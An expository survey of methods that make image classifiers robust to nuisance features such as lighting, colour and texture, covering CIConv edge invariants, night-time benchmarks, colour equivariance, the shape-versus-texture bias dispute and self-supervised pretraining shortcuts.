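Dimming halves both red and green, so the brick's ratio of red to green stays the same. The lamp weakens green more than red, which raises the ratio. Neither change affects the ratio of mortar to brick within one channel. In logarithms, $\ln I_c = \ln L_c + \ln R_c$, so subtracting neighbouring pixels that receive the same light cancels the lighting term, $\ln L_c$. The differences between mortar and brick are 0.41, 1.10 and 1.79 under all three lights.

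This fails if a shadow's edge runs between the brick and the mortar. If the mortar gets half as much light as the brick, the last column becomes 0.75, 1.5 and 3. But the green figure is still twice the red one, because this kind of shadow weakens every channel by the same factor. Comparing pixels and channels together therefore cancels shadows as well.

Darkness also makes ratios unreliable. Under the lamp, the brick's blue value is only 2, so an error of 1 in either direction puts the blue ratio anywhere between 4 and 12.

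### Five edge detectors in a trainable layer

*Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021) introduces CIConv (colour invariant convolution), a layer that makes such comparisons. It sits in front of an ordinary image network and replaces the colour image with a single-channel map of edges. "Zero-shot" means that training uses no night images. Instead, the designer supplies a physical model of how lighting affects an image.

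That model extends the simple one to shiny surfaces. The light that reaches the camera at wavelength $\lambda$ is

$$E(\lambda,x) = e(\lambda,x)\,\big[(1-\rho(x))^2 R(\lambda,x) + \rho(x)\big],$$

where $e$ is the spectrum of the light source and $\rho$ describes the reflection from a glossy surface that never picks up the material's colour. For a matte surface $\rho$ is zero, which leaves light times reflectance.

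Jan-Mark Geusebroek and colleagues had derived five edge detectors from this model in 2001, and CIConv can use any of them. All five start from $E$ (overall brightness), $E_\lambda$ (the slope of the spectrum, roughly red against blue) and $E_{\lambda\lambda}$ (its curvature, roughly red and blue against green). A fixed formula estimates these from the camera's three channels; brightness, for example, is $0.06R + 0.63G + 0.27B$, with $R$, $G$ and $B$ here the channel values. The detectors differ in which changes they ignore:

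| Detector | What it responds to | Intensity of the light | Shadows and shading | Colour of the light | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Changes in brightness and colour | | | | |
| W | The same changes, divided by local brightness | ignores | | | |
| C | Changes in colour relative to brightness | ignores | ignores | | |
| N | Changes in the shape of the log spectrum | ignores | ignores | ignores | |
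| H | Changes in hue | ignores | ignores | | ignores |

W contains terms such as $E_x/E$, where $E_x$ is the rate of change of $E$ across the image. Halving the light halves both $E_x$ and $E$, so the ratio stays the same.

N applies the logarithm to matte surfaces under a source of one colour, whose strength $i(x)$ may vary from place to place:

$$\ln E = \ln e(\lambda) + \ln i(x) + \ln R(\lambda,x).$$

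Differentiating by position removes the light's colour, and differentiating by wavelength removes its strength. Only the surface remains.

Under white light, a highlight adds the same amount at every wavelength. This amount drops out of both $E_\lambda$ and $E_{\lambda\lambda}$, so their ratio, H, depends only on the material.

To measure change across the image, CIConv uses a filter whose width $\sigma$ matters a good deal. A narrow filter keeps fine detail but also noise, and a wide one suppresses both. Lengyel and colleagues let the network learn the width during training. They set $\sigma = 2^s$, which keeps it positive, and train $s$ along with the network's other weights. The layer's output is

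$$\text{CIConv} = \frac{\ln(\text{CI}^2 + \epsilon) - m}{v},$$

where CI is the chosen detector's response, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm over the image.

This last step cancels some lighting by itself. If the whole scene gets half as much light, every $\ln \text{E}^2$ falls by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the change. So even E, which is invariant to nothing according to the table, should be almost unaffected by uniform dimming once it is inside CIConv. W also corrects each place separately, which matters when one corner of a street is under a lamp and the next is dark.

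### Ten kinds of object under one light

Lengyel and colleagues first tested the layer on rendered images, where they could change the lighting alone. For each of ten object classes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models, they rendered 1,000 training images under a single daylight-coloured lamp. The test images showed the same classes under dimmer and brighter lamps, and under lamps ranging from the orange of candlelight (1,900 kelvin) to a strong blue (20,000 kelvin). The network was a ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier.

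With ordinary colour images, accuracy dropped quickly as the lighting became less like that in the training images. All the networks with colour invariants were more stable, and W did best throughout, even under coloured lamps, although N is the only detector designed to ignore the light's colour. The training images were randomly flipped, cropped and rotated, but their colours and brightness were not varied. The ordinary network was therefore not trained on varied lighting, which robot researchers provide by randomising the lamps in a simulator.

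The researchers also compared the networks' average activations on normal and dark test images. Darkness shifted these averages in every layer of the ordinary network, and the shift was smallest in the network with W. This fits the accuracy results, since later layers in the W network receive much the same input in either lighting.

### From daytime photographs to night-time ones

To test on real photographs, Lengyel and colleagues assembled CODaN, a dataset with ten classes of common objects. They trained the networks on 1,000 daytime images per class and tested them on 300 day and 300 night images per class. This time, training included random changes of brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

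| Input | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| Greyscale (luminance) | 80.7% | 51.4% |
| CIConv with E | 79.8% | 50.0% |
| CIConv with W | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| CIConv with C | 78.0% | 53.4% |
| CIConv with N | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| CIConv with H | 75.2% | 50.5% |
| Colour image, network statistics recalculated for each test batch | 79.7% | 55.6% |

W gained 11 points at night and lost nothing by day. Greyscale gained three at night, about what one would expect, since it removes the tint of street lamps but not the darkness. E gained less than two. Uniform dimming should hardly affect E, so its poor result suggests that uneven light is a large part of what makes night photographs difficult.

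Even with W, accuracy was 22 points lower at night than by day. Lighting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. CODaN draws on three existing photo collections, one of them devoted to dark scenes, so the night images may also differ in subject and framing.

The last row of the table shows a competing method that does not change the image. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages from the training data. Recalculating those averages from each batch of test images recovers seven points. However, this requires large batches in which all classes are about equally common, which a car's camera does not provide. W does not have this requirement because it processes each image separately.

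W also combines well with random changes of brightness and colour in training. Without these changes, night accuracy fell to 36.0% for the ordinary network on colour images and 53.6% for W. This was a drop of 12 points for the ordinary network, but W without the changes still beat the ordinary network with them. Rescaling each colour image to a standard mean and spread, a cruder form of normalisation, lowered accuracy to about 42% at night and only 63% by day.

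In a comparison with fixed filter widths, the network learned the width that worked best on daytime images, and this width also worked best at night. That was fortunate, because the network could not have learned from its training data which width suited night images.

### Why the winner ignores so little

C, N and H have an advantage over W in that they ignore shadows, but they can also miss a white line painted on asphalt. If the paint reflects 50% of every colour and the asphalt 10%, all three colour channels change by a factor of five at the edge of the line. They change by the same factor at the edge of a shadow that blocks four fifths of the light. C, N and H respond only to changes in the relation between channels, so they miss both edges. Because the two changes are identical, no detector that compares two neighbouring pixels can keep the line and drop the shadow.

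Much of a street is grey or nearly so, including asphalt, concrete, lane markings and many cars. Grey edges carry a lot of information about the label that the remaining edges don't supply, so removing them lowers the score. Even in daytime, with no shift in lighting, C, N and H scored two to five points below the colour image.

Lengyel and colleagues also found that these three detectors seemed to amplify noise in dark areas. H can do this because it divides by $E_\lambda^2 + E_{\lambda\lambda}^2$, which is close to zero for grey surfaces, so a small error in a dark grey pixel becomes a strong false edge. W keeps the grey edges, but also the shadows. Daytime images contain plenty of shadows, so a network can learn from them that shadows are not objects, but it cannot recover a lane marking that the first layer has deleted.

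### Labelling streets and recognising places

The same layer helped with tasks closer to driving, including semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. It is given here as a percentage. Lengyel and colleagues trained a RefineNet network on the 2,975 daytime images of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, and tested it on two sets of night-time street images.

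| Method | Uses night images in training | Nighttime Driving | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | No | 34.1 | 30.6 |
| RefineNet, recalculated statistics | No | 36.3 | 31.3 |
| RefineNet with W | No | 41.6 | 34.5 |
| Best method in the comparison | Yes | 49.4 | 42.5 |

W gained 7.5 points on the first test set and 3.9 on the second. Of the seven methods that trained on night images, four did no better than W on the first test set, but the best of the seven were well ahead of it on both. A designer who has night images, even unlabelled ones, should probably use them.

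Place recognition means finding photographs of the same place in a collection, which a vehicle can use to work out where it is. Tokyo 24/7 tests this with day and night views of the same streets. On this test, W raised mean average precision, a score that rewards ranking correct matches first, from 79.4 to 83.3 with one network and from 85.0 to 88.3 with a larger one. CLAHE, a much older method of evening out local contrast, scored 84.1 in the same comparison, so W beat it only with the larger network.

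The reflection model only approximates a real street. The invariants assume matte, opaque surfaces and a single even light source, whereas a street at night has dozens of lamps, wet asphalt and car windows. Cameras also process their images before saving them, so pixel values are no longer proportional to light. Lengyel and colleagues take the gains as evidence that an approximate model is still useful, and the results support this.

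Another limitation is that the edge map discards most colour information. The street-labelling task hides this loss because the network has to identify traffic lights but not tell whether they are red. Giving the network the colour image along with the edge map lowered performance in the paper's tests. The paper leaves finding a better way to combine the two to future work.

### Equivariance: keeping colour in a predictable place

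One alternative is to keep the colour but make its effect on the network predictable. An invariant function $f$ gives the same output after a shift in hue, whereas an equivariant one satisfies

$$f(g\cdot x) = g'\cdot f(x),$$

where $g$ is the shift in hue and $g'$ is a known rearrangement of the output. Recolouring the image then moves the network's features around without destroying them. Later layers can use the arrangement if colour matters, or ignore it if it doesn't.

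*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) introduced a network of this kind, CEConv, for changes of hue. It applies several versions of each filter, with the filter's colours rotated by different amounts. Suppose one version responds to red, one to green and one to blue. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 30 then gives the responses 200, 50 and 30. Rotating the pixel's hue by a third of the colour circle moves each value one place, so both the pixel values and the responses become 30, 200 and 50. A layer that takes the largest response gets 200 both times and is invariant to the rotation, while a layer that uses the position of the 200 can still distinguish red from green.

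Other angles can produce invalid colours. Rotating pure red (255, 0, 0) by a sixth of the circle in the same way gives (170, 170, −85), and no image can contain a negative amount of blue. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, point out that such values break CEConv's equivariance and reduce its accuracy. Their network transforms the input image instead of the filter, which cut the equivariance error, the gap between the features' actual and predicted changes, by a factor of more than a thousand. They also extended the idea to saturation and luminance, and report strong generalisation to colours outside the training data and better accuracy from limited data.

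Equivariance to hue would not by itself solve the problem of street lamps. Rotating the hue leaves grey unchanged, but the orange lamp changed the grey mortar from (120, 120, 120) to (60, 36, 12). Equivariance to luminance better matches the change at dusk, at least where the light fades evenly. The method suits objects that come in different colours, such as cars or flowers, and whose colour is sometimes useful to know.

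### Contrast filters, and a large network that does better without them

Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision At Night*, tried a simpler filter modelled on the human retina, where many cells respond to the difference between a small spot and its surroundings. The filter approximates a difference of Gaussians, meaning a sharp image minus a blurred one. It blurs the image $d$ times in succession and subtracts the average of the blurred versions:

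$$I_{\text{contrast}} = I - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} B_i(I).$$

Here $B_i(I)$ is the image after $i$ rounds of blurring, and the main experiments used $d = 5$. One version of the method first converts the image to greyscale. Others keep the red, green and blue channels, or recombine them into light-dark, red-green and blue-yellow channels.

Subtraction removes a neighbourhood's overall brightness, but the differences that remain still depend on the strength of the light. In the red channel, the mortar exceeds the brick by 40 under white light and by 20 when that light is half as strong. W divides by local brightness, so it would give the same result both times. Under the reflection model, this filter should therefore cancel lighting less completely than W.

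The researchers trained networks on Cityscapes and tested them on Dark Zurich and on the night images in ACDC, a collection of street images taken in bad conditions. An extended version of the study, retitled *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, added more networks. The table gives mIoU with ordinary colour images and then with greyscale contrast images, averaged over three runs.

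| Network | Cityscapes (day) | Dark Zurich | ACDC night |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 66.7 → 66.5 | 7.6 → 18.4 | 8.0 → 19.8 |
| SegFormer | 73.9 → 68.7 | 14.0 → 20.0 | 15.8 → 22.8 |
| Mask2Former | 77.4 → 73.9 | 18.2 → 26.2 | 19.7 → 28.5 |
| InternImage-Huge | 86.0 → 84.7 | 53.1 → 45.4 | 55.6 → 49.8 |

The first three networks gained 6 to 12 points at night. By day, SegFormer lost five points and Mask2Former more than three, although Stracke and colleagues conclude that such preprocessing improves robustness without sacrificing accuracy on familiar data. The first three networks also started from very low scores. In experiments by Lengyel and colleagues, RefineNet scored 30.6 on Dark Zurich with no special treatment, more than any of the three reached with the filter. The networks and training differ too much for a strict comparison, however.

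Greyscale alone provided most of the benefit. With greyscale and no contrast filter, DeepLabv3+ scored 19.9 on Dark Zurich and 21.6 on ACDC night, and SegFormer scored 20.6 and 23.0, all slightly above the scores with the filter. The gain from greyscale was much larger than on CODaN. These networks probably relied heavily on colours that street lamps and night-time cameras distort, and removing those colours helped even though the images were still dark.

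In fog, the filter improved only the weakest network. DeepLabv3+'s score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but SegFormer's fell from 63.7 to 52.7, Mask2Former's from 64.7 to 62.2 and InternImage-Huge's from 84.1 to 80.4.

InternImage-Huge, a large pretrained network from 2023, scored roughly twice as high at night with ordinary colour images as the smaller networks did with any form of preprocessing. The greyscale contrast filter lowered its score by 7.7 points on Dark Zurich and 5.8 on ACDC night, and the two versions of the filter that keep colour scored within 0.2 points of the greyscale one. This resembles the finding in pathology that stain normalisation can harm a foundation model that is already robust to differences in staining.

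Two explanations seem plausible. The network may have learned from its pretraining data to use colour and absolute brightness effectively in the dark, in which case the filter deletes useful information. Or the contrast images may look too unlike the pretraining data for further training on Cityscapes to make up the difference. Pretraining a large network on contrast images from the start would distinguish between these explanations, but would take a lot of compute.

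InternImage-Huge still scored 33 points lower on the night images of Dark Zurich than on Cityscapes. More recent pretrained models may have narrowed that gap. A designer who starts from such a model has reason to measure its night performance on unmodified images before adding a layer that discards part of them.

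## Texture and shape in object recognition: a disputed nuisance

Unlike lighting, texture is part of an object. Whether it is a nuisance feature depends on the images a model will be used on. An elephant's wrinkled grey skin helps identify the animal in photographs, but a pencil drawing or a bronze statue lacks it. Researchers also disagree about how much image networks depend on texture, and whether reducing that dependence makes them more robust.

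### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested what happens when texture and shape point to different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. One shows a cat covered in elephant skin. Ten people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, sorted the images into 16 classes. The CNNs had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

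The test's score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. It ignores all other answers. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. To most people the cat in elephant skin was still a cat, while to a standard ResNet-50 it was an elephant.

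In simpler tests, the networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as people did, but they did much worse on silhouettes and line drawings. This may have been because they needed texture, or because silhouettes look very different from their training photographs. The conflict images reduce the second problem because they look more like photographs. All four networks had also classified every source image correctly.

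Texture alone is enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. BagNets are networks that use only small patches of an image, without relating distant parts to one another. With patches of 9×9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Standard training can therefore reduce a network's error considerably without the network learning what whole objects look like.

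### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suppressed texture by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which also randomises colour. On the repainted images, the BagNet with 9×9 patches had the right class among its five best guesses only 10.0% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

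The table compares four training schemes for ResNet-50. Classification accuracy counts only the network's best guess. Detection also requires the network to draw a box around each object. It uses a separate set of photographs, and higher scores are better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 60.2% | 70.6 |
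| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs only | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training on both kinds of image also lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. ImageNet-C is a set of photographs with simulated noise, blur, weather and other corruptions. In a separate test, the network trained only on repainted images performed better than the standard one under almost every distortion. The exception was blur, perhaps because paintings contain many fine details and the network had learned to rely on sharp edges.

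More varied data and longer training may also explain some of these gains, which Geirhos and colleagues attribute to the use of shape. In their results, the network trained only on repainted images had no advantage in detection, despite its strong shape bias. Detection improved when training combined the two kinds of image, which also gave the network more varied data. The network in the last row received 60 further passes over the photographs after its joint training, so its extra half point of accuracy may partly come from longer training.

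### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the conflict test:

- The texture carried colours and pieces of outline with it, so a network that followed it may have used those instead.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger share of the image than the shape had.
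- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each class, which may have steered them towards shape.

They also dispute the conclusion drawn from the test, because a network that classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict may still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. To measure how much networks rely on each feature, they suppressed one feature at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

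The experiment used 50 photographs for each of 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted global shape, and doing the same with a 6×6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, reduced texture, and greyscale conversion removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from an alphabetical list of class names or answering "not clear".

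The table gives accuracy as a share of each participant's or network's accuracy on the original images. The standard ResNet-50 scored 95.4% on the originals, so the table's 80% for it without texture is an actual accuracy of about 76%.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
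| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and longer schedules, more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept without local shape. CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, came closest to human results. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias, and that the conflict test may have detected a dependence on local shape.

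Part of this disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many small bottles side by side as a bottle texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that relies on small bottle outlines is therefore texture-biased by the first definition and shape-biased by the second. Both groups' results are consistent with networks relying on local detail more than people do.

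Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression never isolates a feature cleanly. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, shuffling leaves some shape, and both can add artefacts that cause errors unrelated to the suppressed feature. Some pretrained networks may also have been trained on similar distortions, for example through augmentation that blanks out part of the image. The human results come from brief glimpses of images from only 16 classes.

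The artefacts could matter a lot for the 28% figure. A 6×6 grid cuts an image 224 pixels wide into pieces about 37 pixels across. A BagNet limited to patches of 33 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs. The shuffled pieces therefore contain plenty of evidence about the class, and some of the ResNet-50's loss of accuracy may come from the seams between them, which its training photographs didn't have.

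### How much damage does each operation do?

The operations also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured their effects on images and found that a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, whereas the 6×6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could therefore simply mean that shuffling removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

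Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They argue that measurements of texture and outline can't put the two operations on one scale. Moving an image sideways by five pixels, for instance, sharply lowers the shape measurements but leaves the object as recognisable as before. They instead estimated how well the classes could still be told apart. For each level of suppression they computed

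$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $J$ is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them, based on a fixed set of hand-designed image features. If $J$ falls from 4 to 1, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.75.

They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. At equal SDI, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

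However, Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as the scale. Gaussian blur softens outlines along with textures, and Burgert and colleagues had preferred the bilateral filter because it keeps shape more intact. Grid distortion bends contours without breaking them, so it may preserve much of the local shape that shuffling destroys. Testing the original shuffle and bilateral filter at equal SDI would show how much of the reversal comes from the calibration. The index may also be unreliable, because its reference space was built with up to 512 components from the same 800 images it was then used to measure.

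The two studies agree about colour. Greyscale conversion reduced accuracy least in all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested. The CNNs kept 91% of their accuracy on average, and the vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image, kept 96%. However, tests with sixteen broad classes probably understate the value of colour, because a car is recognisable in any colour, while two species of bird may be hard to tell apart without it.

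### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also applied their test to three fields, with five datasets in each. Comparing fields avoids some of the problem of unequal damage, because every field undergoes the same operation. They used a ResNet-50 throughout and rescaled its accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

$$\text{rescaled accuracy} = \frac{a_{\text{suppressed}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{chance}}}.$$

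With ten equally common classes, a fall from 90% to 50% gives $(50-10)/(90-10) = 0.5$.

Networks for everyday photographs, including collections of pets and flowers, depended most on local shape. Smoothing textures or converting the images to greyscale made them perform only slightly worse. Suppressing two features at once gave the same ranking. The networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

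Results varied more across medical datasets. Converting the images to greyscale substantially reduced performance on most of them. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced performance moderately on images of tissue and blood cells but little on images of retinas and skin.

Models relied on texture most when classifying satellite and aerial images. Fields and residential areas form repeating patterns without a characteristic outline, so smoothing removes much of what identifies them. Converting the images to greyscale also reduced performance, probably because colours correlate with particular types of land cover. Training a satellite model on repainted images, as is advised for everyday photographs, would suppress its most useful feature.

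A drop in performance on this test shows that the trained network depended on the feature, but the feature may still be a nuisance. For example, a network for tissue slides can depend on colour partly because it has learned one hospital's stain. The networks in Burgert and colleagues' test performed worse when colour was removed after training, but networks trained on greyscale slides came close to the best colour methods in the comparison by Tellez and colleagues.

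To measure how much removing a feature itself reduces accuracy, one has to train the network without that feature. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, did this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs. Networks trained and tested on greyscale images were less accurate than those trained and tested on colour images. Adding edge maps, gradients or wavelet features to the colour image helped some architectures but not others.

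### Does less reliance on texture make a network robust?

If shape bias caused the robustness that Geirhos and colleagues observed, other ways of increasing shape bias should also improve robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested this by training on edge maps, which show an object's contours and almost no texture. They used the ResNet-18 architecture and images from 20 ImageNet classes. They trained each network first on one kind of image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs, so every network reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs.

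The table shows how many of 100 conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Training images | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
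| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps gave networks a stronger shape bias than training on repainted photographs, but did not make them more robust. The most robust network had one of the weakest shape biases. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps because it is strong data augmentation that keeps images fairly natural, and that shape bias is a by-product. Repainting with styles from other training photographs worked nearly as well as repainting with styles from paintings.

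In the second stage of training, errors on edge maps counted only a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a higher weight lowered accuracy on clean images. This low weight may have reduced any benefit from edge maps, which complicates the comparison. But the network that moved from edge maps to repainted photographs, whose errors counted in full, was also less robust than the one trained on repainted photographs from the start, even though it classified nearly twice as many conflict images by shape.

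A further experiment suggests that an ordinary network already contains robust features but gives them little weight. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs, froze its filters, and used blurred images to retune only the scale and offset in its normalisation layers. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The retuning used the same corruption as the test, so this isn't a remedy for unknown corruptions.

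*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, and found that shape bias did not reliably predict generalisation. On images similar to the training data, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. On ImageNet-A, which contains unusually difficult natural photographs, only networks with a strong texture bias improved significantly. For other kinds of shift, the relationship often depended on whether the comparison included adversarially trained networks, which learn from images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors.

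Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias with the conflict images, so faults in those images affect their result too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture an image showed. Agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shape bias also does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

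Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images that show either shape or texture, drawn from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. The score for each cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the correct class's position in the network's ranking of all classes, so a first place scores 1 and a second place scores 0.5. On these images, texture made up 49% of a standard ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score, whereas the conflict images had given a texture preference of 77%.

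With the new scores, networks that responded more strongly to both cues were also more accurate on ImageNet, and a relative preference for shape was associated with higher accuracy. This contradicts the negative relationship that Gavrikov and Keuper found on familiar images. It still doesn't support the original claim about robustness, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without distribution shift. They also validated the benchmark partly by checking that networks scored higher on shape preference after training methods expected to increase it, so the benchmark is weak evidence that those methods work as expected.

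### Learning edges from an event camera

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) returns to edge maps, but in a different role. Its data come from an event camera, whose pixels respond only when brightness changes. When the camera or the scene moves, outlines produce strong signals and plain surfaces almost none. The camera records no colour. The training data came from an existing dataset made by pointing an event camera at ImageNet photographs on a monitor.

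They used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher classified event images, and the student classified the matching colour photographs. The student's training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + 0.2\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\text{teacher}}(x_{\text{event}}),\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{photo}})\big].$$

The first term rewards the correct label, and the second penalises differences from the teacher's probabilities. Setting $T$ to 3 evens out both networks' probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher gives higher probabilities. After training, the student needs only an ordinary camera. Because the student still receives colour, this method encourages invariance but does not guarantee it.

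On greyscale photographs, the student scored 64.6% and a network with standard training scored 62.4%. On colour photographs, the student scored 69.7% and the standard network 73.9%. The student therefore lost 5.1 percentage points when colour was removed, while the standard network lost 11.5. With these figures, the student would have the higher overall accuracy only if more than about two thirds of the images were grey.

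The next table compares it with a student whose teacher learned from computed edge maps, and with a network trained on photographs and repainted photographs. All are ResNet-34 networks. The hue column averages over ten rotations of the image's colours, and the noise column shows how many points of accuracy each network lost when high-frequency noise covered the image.

| Training | Photographs | Rotated hues | Sketches | Loss from noise |
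|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 61.8% | 23.7% | 29.6 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 28.1% | 12.2 |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 27.9% | 35.5 |
| Photographs and repainted photographs | 72.2% | 62.3% | 30.8% | 10.3 |

A designer worried only about colour does not need the event camera, because the edge-map teacher gave slightly better results on rotated hues and reduced ordinary accuracy less. Repainting did best on sketches but hardly helped with hue. Of the three, only the event-camera teacher also clearly helped on new tasks, raising average accuracy over 19 other datasets by 1.6 points. None of these networks was trained on greyscale images, although that would be the simplest remedy for a change of hue.

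The event-trained student was also more vulnerable to some corruptions. Heavy pixelation, which breaks up contours, reduced its accuracy proportionally more than the standard network's. Its accuracy also fell more steeply when the researchers shuffled pieces of the image. Kihara and colleagues cite Burgert and colleagues and describe their own result as a shift of preference towards shape, without claiming that the student relies less on texture.

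A longer training schedule and stronger augmentation reduced the student's advantage over the standard network from 3.6 to 1.8 points on rotated hues and from 4.4 to 2.0 on sketches. On ordinary photographs, the standard network reached 75.9% and the student 70.8%, so the student's disadvantage grew from 4.2 to 5.1 points.

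## Pretraining without labels: ignoring colour helps one task and harms another

A designer who converts digits to greyscale already knows what the network is for, but in self-supervised pretraining the network learns before anyone has settled on a task. Software generates a puzzle from unlabelled images, such as working out how two pieces of a photograph fit together. The puzzle is meant only to teach the network useful features, which are the numbers that its inner layers compute from an image. Other people then reuse the network for tasks such as recognising birds or finding tumours, either by training a small classifier on its features, as with the pathology models, or by fine-tuning it.

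A network can solve some pretraining tasks using a nuisance feature such as colour, in which case it learns little else. But suppressing that feature may remove information that a later task needs.

### A puzzle solved with lens errors

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network on pairs of neighbouring patches from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, without using the labels. The network had to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. A network that recognises a cat's eye and a cat's ear can infer that the ear belongs above the eye, so the task should teach it about objects. To discourage easier solutions, the researchers left a gap of about half a patch so that textures didn't continue from one patch to the next, and shifted each patch by up to seven pixels to make long lines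 less helpful.

The network also learned to use chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green channel comes out a little smaller than the red and blue ones. Edges away from the centre of the photograph therefore have thin green and magenta fringes, which vary with position. A network that detects these fringes can work out where each patch lay relative to the lens, and so where the two patches lay relative to each other, without recognising what the photograph shows.

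Doersch and colleagues noticed this when they searched for patches with similar features. Some matches came from the same part of the photograph, regardless of content. To check, they trained a network to predict the coordinates of single patches. It did poorly overall, but on the best 10% of photographs its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Suppressing the fringes raised the error on the best 10% to 0.321. The remaining advantage over guessing may not come from the fringes, because selecting the best photographs makes any predictor look better, and sky or grass also gives clues to position.

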